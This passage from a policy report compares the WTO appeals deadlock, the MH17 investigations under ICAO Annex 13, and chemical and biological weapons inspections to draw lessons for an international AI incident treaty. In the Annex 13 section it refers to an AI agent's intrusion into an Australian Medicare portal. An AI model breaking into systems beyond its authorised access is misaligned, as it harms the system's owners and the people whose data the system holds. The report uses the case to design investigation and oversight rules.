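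### The interim arrangement

In 2020 sixteen participants, including the EU, China, Brazil and Canada, set up a substitute called the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Members promise in advance to send appeals in disputes with each other to arbitrators. An existing WTO rule lets two parties agree to arbitration, so the participants needed nobody else's consent to start.

By March 2026 the MPIA, an alternative arrangement for WTO appeals, had 61 members, counting the EU and its 27 states separately. Britain joined in 2025 because it saw "no immediate prospect" of ending the deadlock, according to International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The UK Joins the MPIA* (2025). Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) also lists Japan, Malaysia, Pakistan, the Philippines and Vietnam. When Vietnam joined in 2025, the participants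 accounted for 59.5% of world trade (Alchempro's *EU welcomes Vietnam to WTO's alternative arbitration arrangement* (2025)).

The United States, India, Indonesia, South Korea and Türkiye have not joined the arrangement. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* explains that a dispute with any non-participant can still end in an appeal that no functioning body can hear. The EU, the arrangement's main promoter, has itself made such an appeal. In November 2025 the EU and Indonesia both appealed parts of a ruling on European steel duties, after the EU had repeatedly asked Indonesia to join the arrangement.

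Arbitrators had decided only two appeals under the arrangement by March 2026. Okonjo-Iweala argues that its success lies in members' promise not to appeal to the defunct Appellate Body. This is plausible because a state has less reason to appeal merely to stall if it knows the appeal will be heard, but the effect is hard to measure because there is no record of appeals that states chose not to file.

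WTO members missed their own 2024 deadline for reforming the dispute system, and a ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026 made no meaningful progress on WTO reform. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to stay out of action for years and warn that many of the reforms under discussion would weaken appeals.

### Should governments control the judges?

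Fourteen years before the court stopped working, two pairs of American scholars disagreed over whether such a court could last. One pair, Posner and Yoo (2005), argued in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* that effective tribunals are "dependent". States set them up for a particular dispute and staff them with people they can control through reappointment or the threat of retaliation. Posner and Yoo argued that independent judges may let moral ideals or other states' interests influence them, and that governments will then stop complying. As evidence, they cited declining acceptance of the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction. They also saw no clear gain in compliance when the WTO replaced the weaker panels of its predecessor.

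Laurence Helfer and Anne-Marie Slaughter replied the same year that states want independent judges because such judges make the states' promises believable. Governments can restrain them by milder means, such as choosing them carefully, rewriting the rules or criticising bad rulings. In *Why Do States Create New International Courts and Tribunals?* (Opinio Juris, 2006), Helfer cited more than a dozen new tribunals in fifteen years, wider acceptance of their jurisdiction and growing caseloads.

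Both sets of evidence have gaps. Tribunals that hear only the disputes both sides choose to submit get easier cases, so their good compliance record may have little to do with control over the judges. Posner and Yoo also treated the successful European courts as a special case, which excluded some of the strongest evidence against their view. A growing caseload does not show that states obey the rulings they most dislike. Governments may also favor a new tribunal because it is easier to control, as Opinio Juris' *The Structure of International Tribunals* (2006) suggested in answer to Helfer.

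The Appellate Body's collapse supports Posner and Yoo less than it first appears to. The United States, the most powerful member, did turn on a court it had helped to create, but the judges were not fully independent. Governments could deny them a second term, and the United States had done so, yet its complaints continued. One reason may be that Posner and Yoo had in mind two states sharing an arbitrator, while these judges answered to more than 160 governments that wanted different things. In such a body, the member most willing to use its veto controls reappointment.

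The panels since 2019 also fit Posner and Yoo's theory poorly. They are temporary and no appeal court supervises them, but by Howse's account they still follow the Appellate Body's earlier rulings, and losing states have kept escaping their decisions. Posner and Yoo could fairly answer that, unlike in ordinary arbitration, the accused state never agreed to have the particular case heard.

Helfer and Slaughter's argument is supported by the 132 members asking for the court back and the 61 that have bound themselves to a replacement. Their argument is weaker on the milder restraints on judges. The United States criticised rulings for years without getting the change it wanted, and Opinio Juris' *Competition and Control* (2008) had already disputed Helfer's view that existing controls were enough. On balance, the episode supports having independent judges, provided that governments have a workable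 way to correct the law those judges make and no single government can remove them all.

### Lessons for an AI review body

The rule for appointing investigators matters most. If a treaty on AI incidents required every member to approve each investigator, the United States or China could stop all reviews without leaving the treaty. An outside official could make the appointments when a state will not, as in the South China Sea case. An AI body could also keep a list of pre-approved investigators and let them serve until someone replaces them. The list would also save time, which matters when a developer routinely deletes its logs. A home state could reasonably object to an investigator it suspected of working for a rival, but not to the whole list.

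Appeals need a time limit after which the original finding stands. If the WTO had had such a rule, the United States would have had much less to gain from emptying the appeal court, because panel rulings would have become final. In October 2026, almost seven years after the court stopped working, WTO members held a session on making panel rulings final.

Cutting a review body's funding can have the same effect as a veto. In late 2019, American objections led WTO members to cut the Appellate Body's funding sharply for 2020. If an AI review body's members paid according to the size of their AI industries, most of its income would come from the two governments with the most incidents to review. Collecting payments several years in advance would reduce this risk, as would capping any one state's share. A levy on developers would make the body less dependent on governments but more dependent on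 the firms it reviews.

These protections give states more reason to stay out of a body, because members cannot obstruct it from inside. The United States might have left the WTO if it had been unable to block appointments. An AI treaty could offer home states something in exchange, such as a strong say over the rules on secrecy and evidence, and a procedure by which a large majority of members could overturn a legal interpretation for future cases. That procedure would have to exclude findings about what happened in a particular incident, because otherwise governments would be voting on the facts.

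## The investigations into the shooting down of flight MH17

Aviation has the most developed system for investigating accidents across borders, and nearly every state accepts it. The system is weakest when a state may have destroyed the aircraft. On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, killing all 298 people on board. The plane was flying over eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the government. Russia has never accepted responsibility, but investigators and courts established most of what happened because much of the evidence lay outside Russia.

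### How Annex 13 works

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets the rules for accident investigations in *Annex 13* (2024) to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. Under these rules, the state where the accident happened, called the state of occurrence, leads the investigation. It must protect the wreckage, notify the other states concerned and assign the investigation to an authority independent of its aviation regulator. It can delegate the investigation to another state by agreement.

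Up to four other states have a right to take part in the investigation. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* lists them as the state where the aircraft is registered and the states where its operator, designer and manufacturer are based. For a Boeing, the United States is usually the state of both design and manufacture. Each state may send a representative, who can examine the wreckage, see all the relevant evidence and join the discussions about causes. The manufacturer's engineers can come as advisers, supervised by the representative of the manufacturer's state. A state whose citizens died has weaker rights. Its expert may visit the site and receive the final report, but sees only the facts that the investigating state has approved for release.

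Any state must hand over relevant information, including flight recorder data, if the investigators ask for it. The states taking part have 30 days to comment on the draft report, or 60 if they ask for more time. The investigating state must either include the substance of their comments in the report or, if the commenting state prefers, attach the comments to it. A state that disputes a finding can therefore put its objection on record, but it can't block publication. The report should be public within twelve months if possible.

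The investigation's only purpose is to prevent further accidents, and the annex keeps it separate from any proceedings about blame or liability. Investigators may not release witness statements or cockpit recordings for other uses unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future investigations. Prosecutors can still bring charges, but they have to run their own inquiry.

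### How firmly it binds, and why states accept it

After a fatal or serious accident to a foreign aircraft, the convention itself requires a state to hold an inquiry, admit observers from the state of registry, and send that state a report. States can't opt out of these duties, but they can depart from the rest of the annex if they notify ICAO of the difference. They can also register disapproval of an amendment, though the European Union (2026) decided that its members would not do so for the latest one. A government that receives a safety recommendation must reply within 90 days, but it may reply that it will do nothing and explain why. ICAO audits governments but can't fine them. The annex therefore has strong provisions on reporting and access to evidence, but weak ones on the authority of findings and on consequences.

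These limits make the annex easier for states to accept, and states also gain a good deal from it. A crash can happen in any country, and citizens of any country may be on a foreign aircraft. The state of design has the most to lose if investigators find the aircraft faulty, but the annex gives it access to wreckage in other countries. Without the annex, a foreign authority could blame a Boeing aircraft for a crash without any American investigator taking part.

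Air accident investigation is vulnerable when the state of occurrence investigates its own armed forces. Iran shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752 in January 2020 and then led the inquiry, which the Association of Families of Flight PS752 Victims describes as leaving the matter to those responsible. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that conflict zones and suspected hostile acts account for a disproportionate share of investigations that never produce a full public report. In March 2026 ICAO's governing council adopted guidance under which states with a conflict of interest may delegate the investigation, or invite ICAO or third states to observe it. The guidance applies from November 2028, but states can still ignore it and keep control of the investigation.

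### The Dutch Safety Board's findings

Ukraine was the state of occurrence for MH17 and had conflicts of interest. It was fighting in the area, it had its own Buk anti-aircraft missiles, and it had left the airspace above 32,000 feet open to airliners. On 23 July 2014 it delegated the investigation to the Netherlands, which had lost 196 citizens and would otherwise have had only the limited rights of a state whose citizens were among the victims. The Dutch Safety Board led the work, with investigators from Ukraine, Malaysia, the United States, Britain, Australia and Russia taking part.

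Separatists held the crash site. They gave the flight recorders to Malaysian officials within days of the crash, and British investigators extracted the data, but fighting delayed recovery of the wreckage until November. The Dutch team later reassembled the front of the aircraft at an air base in the Netherlands.

The board reported in October 2015 that a Buk missile had exploded just above and to the left of the cockpit. The last milliseconds of the cockpit recording showed the direction of the blast. The wreckage and the bodies of the crew contained metal fragments, some with a bow-tie shape found in one type of Buk warhead. The board calculated that the launch site lay within an area of about 320 square kilometres in eastern Ukraine. It did not say who had fired, since that was a question of blame. It also concluded that Ukraine had had sufficient reason to close the airspace completely,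 which counts against the idea that the board was protecting Ukraine.

### The criminal case and the veto

The Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine ran a separate criminal inquiry, the Joint Investigation Team (Ukrainian News' *Russia appeals to International Court of Justice ICAO decision on flight MH17*). In 2016 it concluded that the Buk had come from Russia and was fired from separatist territory, according to Value the Markets' *Russia is responsible for downing MH17 over Ukraine in 2014*. In 2018 it traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade based in Kursk.

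In July 2015, the five countries asked the UN Security Council to create a criminal tribunal. Eleven of the fifteen members voted in favour and three abstained, but Russia vetoed the resolution. It argued that creating a tribunal before the investigation had finished was premature, and that the tribunal would be open to political pressure. But the early timing had an advantage, because states could agree on a court before they knew whom the evidence would implicate.

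A trial still took place after the veto, because the five countries decided in 2017 to prosecute in the Netherlands under Dutch law. But a Dutch court lacked the Security Council's power to order every UN member to hand over suspects.

In November 2022 the district court in The Hague sentenced two Russians, Igor Girkin and Sergei Dubinsky, and a Ukrainian, Leonid Kharchenko, to life imprisonment in their absence. It acquitted a fourth man, Oleg Pulatov, for lack of evidence that he was involved (TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*). He was the only defendant who sent lawyers. The court also found that Russia had controlled the separatists' self-declared republic in Donetsk since at least May 2014, according to Gwara Media's *Russia was found responsible for downing Malaysia Airlines MH17 flight in 2014*.

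Russia has not handed over the convicted men, and its constitution forbids extraditing its own citizens. In 2024 a Russian court jailed Girkin for four years, but for extremism, after he criticised how Russia was fighting its war in Ukraine.

### The 2025 rulings and Russia's appeal

The Netherlands and Australia could not sue Russia directly at the International Court of Justice, because Russia had not accepted its jurisdiction. But Russia had joined the Chicago Convention, which lets ICAO's 36-state council decide disputes about the treaty. In March 2022 the two countries brought a case under Article 3 *bis*, which forbids the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The council rejected Russia's objection to its jurisdiction (Australian Foreign Minister's *ICAO Council Decision on Jurisdiction in MH17 legal proceedings*). Russia withdrew from the case in 2024, complaining that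 ICAO had refused to hold an independent investigation and that most of the council was biased (Kommersant's *МИД России: Москва будет добиваться отмены решения по рейсу MH17*).

On 12 May 2025 the ICAO Council found Russia responsible for the downing of flight MH17 (Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025)). It issued the formal decision on 30 June and called on Russia to negotiate reparations with the Netherlands and Australia.

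The European Court of Human Rights ruled on 9 July 2025 that Russia was responsible for the deaths on MH17, whatever the nationality of the missile crew, because Russia controlled the separatist territory. Russia had stopped being a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, but the court could still rule on earlier events. It found that whoever fired the missile had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft and had not taken enough care to check. It also found that Russia had failed to investigate the crash properly, which had made the relatives' suffering worse.

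In September 2025 Russia appealed against the ICAO ruling to the International Court of Justice, as the Chicago Convention allows. Russia is therefore the applicant in a court whose jurisdiction it had declined to accept in general. It filed its written case on 29 June 2026. The Netherlands and Australia are due to answer before the hearings, a stage that the Russian foreign ministry's legal director expects to be long (RIA Novosti's *Россия будет добиваться отмены решения совета ИКАО по MH17* (2026)). In November the ministry said it was challenging the ruling on nine grounds and that the ruling had no effect in the meantime (Prime's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026)). The appeal has therefore already given Russia more time, although unlike an appeal at the WTO, it goes to a court that has judges to hear it.

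The court has not yet decided who shot down MH17. In 2024 it rejected Ukraine's claim about the crash under a treaty against financing terrorism because it read the treaty as covering money, not weapons.

### Russia's objections

Russian explanations of the crash have changed. In July 2014 the defence ministry said that a Ukrainian fighter had been close to the airliner. In 2015 Almaz-Antey, the state-owned company that makes the Buk, agreed that a Buk missile had destroyed the aircraft but calculated that it was launched from territory that Russia said Ukraine controlled. In 2018 the ministry produced documents that it said traced the missile to a Ukrainian unit.

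Russia's claims that a Ukrainian fighter shot down the aircraft and that a Ukrainian Buk missile did so cannot both be true, and the Dutch Safety Board ruled out an attack from the air. The Hague court considered the missile manufacturer Almaz-Antey's calculation of a different launch site and still placed the launch in a separatist-held field near Pervomaiskyi. Even if genuine, the documents Russia released to trace the missile to a Ukrainian unit would not prove that Ukraine fired it, because both armies inherited Soviet missiles and a weapon's first owner need not be the one that fired it. But a rival account can be useful to a government without convincing any judge, because it gives supporters something to believe and investigators have to spend time testing it.

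Russia has a better argument about who investigated. It calls the Netherlands an interested party and says the investigators relied on evidence that Ukraine had fabricated (Meduza's *Russia appeals U.N. aviation authority ruling holding it responsible for 2014 downing* (2025)). This objection is weak against the safety investigation, in which Russia took part and which criticised Ukraine, but stronger against the criminal inquiry, where Ukraine was a full partner and supplied many of the intercepted phone calls. The Dutch judges had to decide how far to trust that material, and their acquittal of Pulatov suggests that they did not simply accept the prosecution's case.

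Russia also says that the investigations fell short of Security Council Resolution 2166, which called for a full, thorough and independent international investigation. The Council adopted the resolution with Russia's support four days after the crash. The Dutch could answer that the resolution called for an investigation that followed civil aviation guidelines, and that those guidelines allowed Ukraine to delegate the work.

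Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, is right that members of ICAO's council represent governments and are not independent judges. The appeal to the International Court of Justice partly corrects for this. Russia would have a stronger complaint about how the council weighed the evidence if it had stayed in the proceedings to contest that evidence.

Russia's legal argument with the widest consequences is that the Chicago Convention does not apply in an armed conflict (AFP, *Russia Files ICJ Appeal Over MH17 Plane Crash Ruling*, 2025). Article 89 preserves states' freedom of action in war. *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention* (Pezzano, 2026) examines whether a state that started the fighting can rely on that article. If the ICJ accepted a broad version of Russia's argument, the ban on shooting at airliners might protect them least in conflict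 zones, where they most need it.

### What investigators could learn without Russia

Russia did not control enough of the evidence to prevent a finding. The wreckage lay in Ukraine, the bodies went to the Netherlands, and the recorders went to Britain. Local people had photographed and filmed the Buk launcher on a trailer and posted the images online. Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public data, matched the launcher to one filmed earlier in a convoy inside Russia.

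Russia also could not block every legal route, because its veto applied only in the Security Council. The Dutch court, ICAO's council and the European court each had a separate legal basis, and the last two got their jurisdiction from treaties that Russia had joined long before the crash.

Investigators found out least where the evidence was inside Russia. They have not publicly identified the crew who fired the missile or established exactly why they did so. When they suspended the criminal inquiry in February 2023, they said there were strong indications that President Vladimir Putin had approved the supply of the missile system, but that the evidence was not conclusive. Putin also has immunity in Dutch courts for as long as he is head of state (Radio Svoboda's *Суд визнав відповідальність Росії*). The relatives have not yet received any reparations from Russia as a result of the rulings.

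### Annex 13 applied to an AI intrusion

The intrusion by OpenAI's agent into an Australian Medicare portal shows how far the aviation roles can transfer to AI.

| Role or evidence | Flight MH17 | Medicare intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| State of occurrence | Ukraine | Australia |
| State of registry | Malaysia | No equivalent, as no state registers models this way |
| State of the operator | Malaysia | United States, since OpenAI ran the agent |
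| State of design and manufacture | United States | United States |
| Evidence in the state of occurrence | Wreckage, missile fragments, witnesses | Server records, files the agent wrote |
| Evidence elsewhere | Military records in Russia | Agent's logs, instructions and model, held by OpenAI |

The case would have started with a notice from the US government. When the state of occurrence doesn't know about a serious incident, the annex requires the state of registry or of the operator to tell it. A message between governments would probably not have sat unread in a public mailbox for a day and a half. But the US government would first have had to know about the incident, so American law would need to require OpenAI to report it.

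An independent Australian authority would then have led the investigation, with an American representative taking part and OpenAI's engineers advising. They could have explained the logs and challenged mistakes in the draft. Australia would normally have published the report within a year, with any American objections attached, whereas it has withheld the review it actually carried out.

Under Annex 13, the state of design joins a crash investigation partly to see the wreckage, which is usually in the state that leads the investigation. This is one of its best reasons to join, and an AI version of Annex 13 would remove it, because after an AI intrusion the home state's firm already has most of the evidence. The United States gains access to foreign wreckage from Annex 13, but under an AI version it would mainly give other states access to its firms' evidence.

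The duty to share information would not fully solve this, because it covers only information "available" to a state, and the American government might have no copy of OpenAI's logs. An AI treaty would still depend on a domestic law requiring the firm to keep its logs and hand them over.

Aviation has begun to deal with a similar problem. Since 26 November 2026 the annex has also covered certified remotely piloted aircraft, whose pilot may be far from the crash. Investigators are entitled to examine evidence including the pilot's control station and the data link. An AI treaty could give investigators the same right to examine the developer's logs and software.

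The roles become harder to assign when a different company runs the agent. If a Brazilian firm used an American model and its agent broke into an Australian site, Brazil would be the state of the operator and the United States the state of design. Each firm might hold only part of the records. One faulty model can get into systems in many countries at once, and each of those countries would be a state of occurrence with a right to lead its own inquiry. They could delegate the work to a single investigator, as Ukraine did. The home state would be a convenient choice because the logs are there, but it would have the same conflict of interest that Iran had over PS752. Victims would find it easier to trust a third state, or a standing international team with the home state taking part.

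Keeping blame out of the investigation would also be difficult. An intrusion by an AI agent may be both a malfunction and a crime, so police might want the same logs as the safety investigators. If an AI treaty kept the two inquiries separate, as the annex does, the police would need their own legal means of getting evidence from another country.

A false account of an AI incident would be harder to disprove than Russia's false accounts of MH17. Investigators could compare Russia's claims with fragments, recordings and bystanders' videos. If a developer or its government gave a misleading account of what an agent had done, Australia could check little beyond the parts that involved its own server. Developers could reduce the problem by regularly giving an outside body a cryptographic fingerprint of their logs, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters them. Firms might accept this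 more readily than an inspection because the code does not reveal the logs' contents. The fingerprint would not prove that the logs were complete when it was made.

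## Chemical weapons inspections, which industry accepted, and biological ones, which it resisted

In the 1990s the United States helped negotiate two sets of rules for letting international inspectors into private factories. American chemical companies lobbied for the first set, in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. American drug companies objected to the second, a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, and the US government rejected it in 2001. Frontier AI shares features with both industries.

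### How chemical inspections work

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention neither make nor keep chemical weapons. Many ingredients of these weapons have ordinary uses, so the convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents such as sarin and other substances with almost no civilian use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make both inks and mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War gas now used to make plastics. Plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals form a fourth group, because a state could convert some of these plants to make weapons.

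A firm with such chemicals reports to its own government, which sends the OPCW a national declaration. Declarations of past activity are due within 90 days after the year ends, and declarations of planned Schedule 1 activity are due at least 90 days before the year begins, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

The OPCW then chooses declared plants for routine inspection, without needing to suspect a violation. It gives Schedule 2 plants 48 hours' notice and plants in Schedule 3 or the fourth group five days' notice. Inspectors compare the plant and its records with the declaration and look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. No country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year of Schedule 3 and fourth-group plants combined, which limits the burden on states with large chemical industries.

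A member state that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority vote within 12 hours, so an accused state and a few allies cannot block it. The host state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country, and must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival.

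Inspectors and hosts then negotiate managed access. Staff can put away sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether listed substances are present. If they close off an area, they must still make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in another way. For example, a company might hide the design of a reactor but let inspectors test the reactor's waste for traces of nerve agent.

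The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025. Of these, 130 were at plants in the fourth group, 49 at Schedule 2 sites, 11 at Schedule 1 sites and 10 at Schedule 3 sites. It planned 210 for 2026, but OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) warned that travel costs and poor security might prevent it from completing them all. It planned 241 for 2027, which would restore its pre-pandemic annual target. In November 2026 Britain welcomed the money for this in the revised budget, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

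Routine inspections work best when declarations are honest. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and the OPCW reported for years that its declaration was incomplete. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025) reported confirmation that the former government had tried to mislead inspectors. That confirmation came only after the government fell in December 2024.

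No challenge inspection has ever taken place under the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) nevertheless describes the power to hold them as crucial to the convention's effectiveness. The threat of inspection may deter some cheating, but this is hard to test. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) observe that states have not requested these inspections when the suspect had a powerful patron. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger AI inspections automatically. An incident treaty could use a similar trigger, such as a confirmed intrusion into a foreign government's system, so that a small state would not have to accuse the United States or China.

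### Why American chemical companies supported the convention

The chemical industry helped to design the inspections. Its trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, advised American negotiators through the 1980s, including on how to protect confidential information. From the late 1980s governments held trial inspections at working plants, so firms could see what inspectors would need and object to particular procedures while the treaty was still being negotiated. CSIS, a Washington research institute, later called the industry a "valuable partner" in drawing up the monitoring rules.

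Staying out would also have cost the companies money. From 2000, members could no longer trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. The association, a lobby group, estimated that American firms could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not join. Even if that figure was too high, the trade ban meant that firms could not avoid the convention's costs by keeping their government out.

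The chemical industry also had its reputation to protect. Companies that made pesticides and plastics did not want the public to associate them with poison gas, particularly after Western suppliers turned out to have sold ingredients and equipment to Iraq's weapons programme. Firms that made no weapons could expect inspectors to confirm that.

American law later gave firms more protection against leaks. The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* lets a company seek compensation from the US government if an inspector takes or reveals its proprietary information. Once the company makes a basic case, the government must disprove it. The law also imposes sanctions of at least ten years on an inspector whose leak makes the government liable, and at least five years on a foreign government that knowingly encouraged such a leak. The Act shows that a home state can offer its firms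 such protection without changing a treaty, though it came too late to explain why the industry backed ratification in 1997.

### The limits the United States set

The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. One bars sending samples collected in the United States to a foreign laboratory for analysis. Another requires officials to get a warrant if a site's owner refuses consent. For a challenge inspection, it must be a criminal warrant based on probable cause.

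The implementing law also contains the sample ban, and its *National security exception* (US Code, 2019) lets the president "deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States" on deciding that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests" of the country. The exception was still in the US Code in April 2026.

The convention has no such exception. Its negotiators designed managed access partly for sites with military secrets, so a president who used this power against a challenge inspection would probably be breaking the treaty, even though American law allows it. Nobody has tested this, because no state has requested a challenge inspection. Other governments could cite the American law to justify refusing one.

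The sample ban is easier to defend, because a foreign laboratory might analyse a chemical sample for commercial purposes as well as for evidence of a weapon. But a suspicious government may not trust a clean result from a laboratory in the country under inspection. The ban has little effect on routine inspections, since only six sampling missions were planned worldwide in 2025.

A treaty on AI incidents could probably still work with a similar rule that kept logs and model weights inside the home state, as long as foreign reviewers could travel there to examine them. Copying section 307, which lets the president refuse an inspection, would do much more damage. Few challenge inspections would concern an ordinary paint factory, but a president could plausibly claim that almost any frontier model affects national security.

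The United States was also slow to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention. Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998, and routine inspections of American commercial plants began only in 2000, about three years after the convention took effect.

### The failed biological protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ and toxin weapons but provides no inspectors. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that Moscow had violated it. Tucker (1998), in *Strengthening the BWC*, counted 140 members, including several that other governments suspected of seeking biological weapons, such as Iraq and North Korea.

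Members began negotiating a protocol in 1995. By 2001 the draft combined declarations of the most relevant facilities, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. Inspectors would visit some sites at random and others to clear up questions about a declaration. The draft's managed access rules resembled those for chemical weapons inspections. A joint paper by FAS (a scientists' group) and PhRMA (the American drug companies' trade association) describes a host's right to take whatever measures it thought necessary to protect confidentiality, and its duty to offer inspectors other ways of answering their questions.

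PhRMA's main worries were the loss of confidential business information, unfair damage to companies' reputations and expensive new regulation, according to *Industry's Role, Concerns, and Interests*. PhRMA said none of its companies made biological weapons and any inspection system should presume them innocent. An industry source told Seachrist, a reporter for the trade publication BioWorld, that a company could not guarantee the exact number of fermenters in a plant on any given day, so an error in that number should not trigger a visit. Industry officials also said a cheater warned of a routine visit could flush the equipment with bleach.

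The companies argued that visits would expose confidential business information and still miss violations. Both could be true, since an honest company might leave its production methods in view while a violator removed the evidence. The Cato Institute's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* added that a hostile government would declare its weapons laboratories confidential and keep inspectors out.

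Supporters replied that visits could deter cheating even if they didn't uncover it. The Arms Control Association cites Douglas MacEachin, a former CIA deputy director, who argued that the best place for a government to hide a weapons programme would be a commercial plant, where it could explain its purchases. If the government had to declare the plant and the plant might be visited, it would probably move the work to a secret site, which would be riskier and more complicated to run.

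Trial visits gave both sides some evidence. In one, at a government-owned facility, visitors obtained only limited proprietary information, which suggests that managed access worked fairly well. But the visitors became more concerned about areas closed to them, even when the hosts offered alternatives. They also found it almost impossible to show that no illicit work had taken place, so an innocent site could remain under suspicion even if managed access protected its proprietary information.

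On 25 July 2001, after 23 negotiating sessions over six and a half years, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol in his *Statement by the United States to the Ad Hoc Group* (Mahley, 2001). He said it would not make compliance easier to verify, would not increase confidence in compliance, would do little to deter countries seeking weapons, and "would put national security and confidential business information at risk" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). The Acronym Institute reported that the United States would not accept the text "even with changes".

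Whitehair and Brugger reported in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the talks collapsed just after over 50 of the roughly 55 participating states had endorsed the draft as the basis for an agreement. The talks might have failed even without the U.S. rejection, because some governments were withholding agreement until the others met their demands, and Western states would have had to choose between giving up and accepting a weaker text.

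The convention has since grown to 189 members but still had no inspection body in November 2026, according to Prior's *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (2026). In December 2022 members created a working group whose subjects included compliance and verification. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban using AI. In June 2026 *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* still described formal verification as politically unattainable. The United States and Russia continue to accuse each other of violations, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026).

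### Explaining the different outcomes

Commercial secrets explain the drug companies' objections better than they explain the government's decision. Chemical inspectors can limit a test to a list of banned substances, but a biological sample may contain the living organism that makes a company's product, and a thief could grow more of it. Drug companies therefore had more to fear from sampling than chemical companies did, although they were used to inspections because American drug regulators visit their factories. If leaks had been the government's only concern, it could have offered compensation and sanctions like those in the chemical law.

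The technical argument is stronger, because a militarily useful chemical arsenal usually requires large quantities of material, whereas a small culture of bacteria can quickly be grown into a large one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* also cites the number of governments and firms involved, the worldwide spread of research skills and the many legitimate uses of the technology. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) groups chemical and biological weapons together as products of observable facilities that leave physical traces. The trial visit suggests that this is too optimistic about biology, where a trace may not show what the facility was for.

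But the difficulty of verification does not fully justify the rejection, because the alternative was a convention with no inspections. James Leonard, another witness at a congressional hearing that month, acknowledged that the protocol was imperfect but thought it would still improve American security, according to the introduction to Mahley (2001), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*.

Military programmes probably account for part of the difference. In 1985 Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American chemical stockpile, so chemical inspectors threatened little the armed forces planned to keep. But the government was running secret biodefence research. Six weeks after the rejection, The New York Times revealed that the Pentagon had built a small germ factory from commercially available equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same. Officials considered the work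 legal, but it would have been awkward to explain to foreign inspectors. This fits the security reason Mahley gave, though it does not show how much weight the government gave that reason.

The change of administration only partly explains the US position. George W. Bush, who had replaced Bill Clinton six months earlier, may well be responsible for the refusal to negotiate changes. But Clinton's officials had already tried to defeat proposals for random visits, according to Seachrist, and Mahley had worked on the issue under both presidents. In 2009 Barack Obama's administration also declined to revive the protocol talks.

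The effect of industry's part in designing inspections is harder to assess. The chemical companies worked with negotiators for years, but they may have done so because they already expected a treaty they could accept. In 2004 CSIS brought together more than a dozen senior drug and biotechnology experts, who drew up plans for trial inspections of biological sites. Their willingness suggests an earlier joint effort might have reduced the opposition, although it could not have removed the government's security concerns.

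The two proposals also came at different times. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), an institute at Uppsala University, counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The end of the Cold War may have made the chemical convention unusually easy to conclude. These counts are partly circular evidence, because the rejection of the biological protocol is one reason the count for the 2000s is zero.

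The government seems to have refused mainly because verification was weak and it was doing secret defence work. Drug companies had little reason to argue against the refusal, because they faced no threat to their exports like the one that had led the chemical industry to lobby for ratification.

### How frontier AI compares

| Factor | Chemicals | Biology | Frontier AI | AI factor favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
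| Commercial secrets | Tests can be limited to listed substances | A sample may contain the product | Logs can answer some questions, but others require the model | Refusal, unless access is narrow |
| Verification | Large quantities, physical traces | Small quantities, quick to remove | Detailed logs, but the firm holds them | Acceptance if firms must keep logs |
| Military interest | US was destroying its stockpile | Secret defensive research | Growing military use | Refusal |
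| Cost of staying out | Lost exports | No comparable trade ban | None yet | Refusal |
| Reputation | Inspection separates firms from weapons | Firms feared false suspicion | Firms gain prestige from leading but need public trust | Either |
| Firms covered | Many | Many | Few leading developers | Acceptance |
| Industry's part in design | Early and extensive | More limited | Firms are asking for shared rules | Acceptance, if they accept legal duties |

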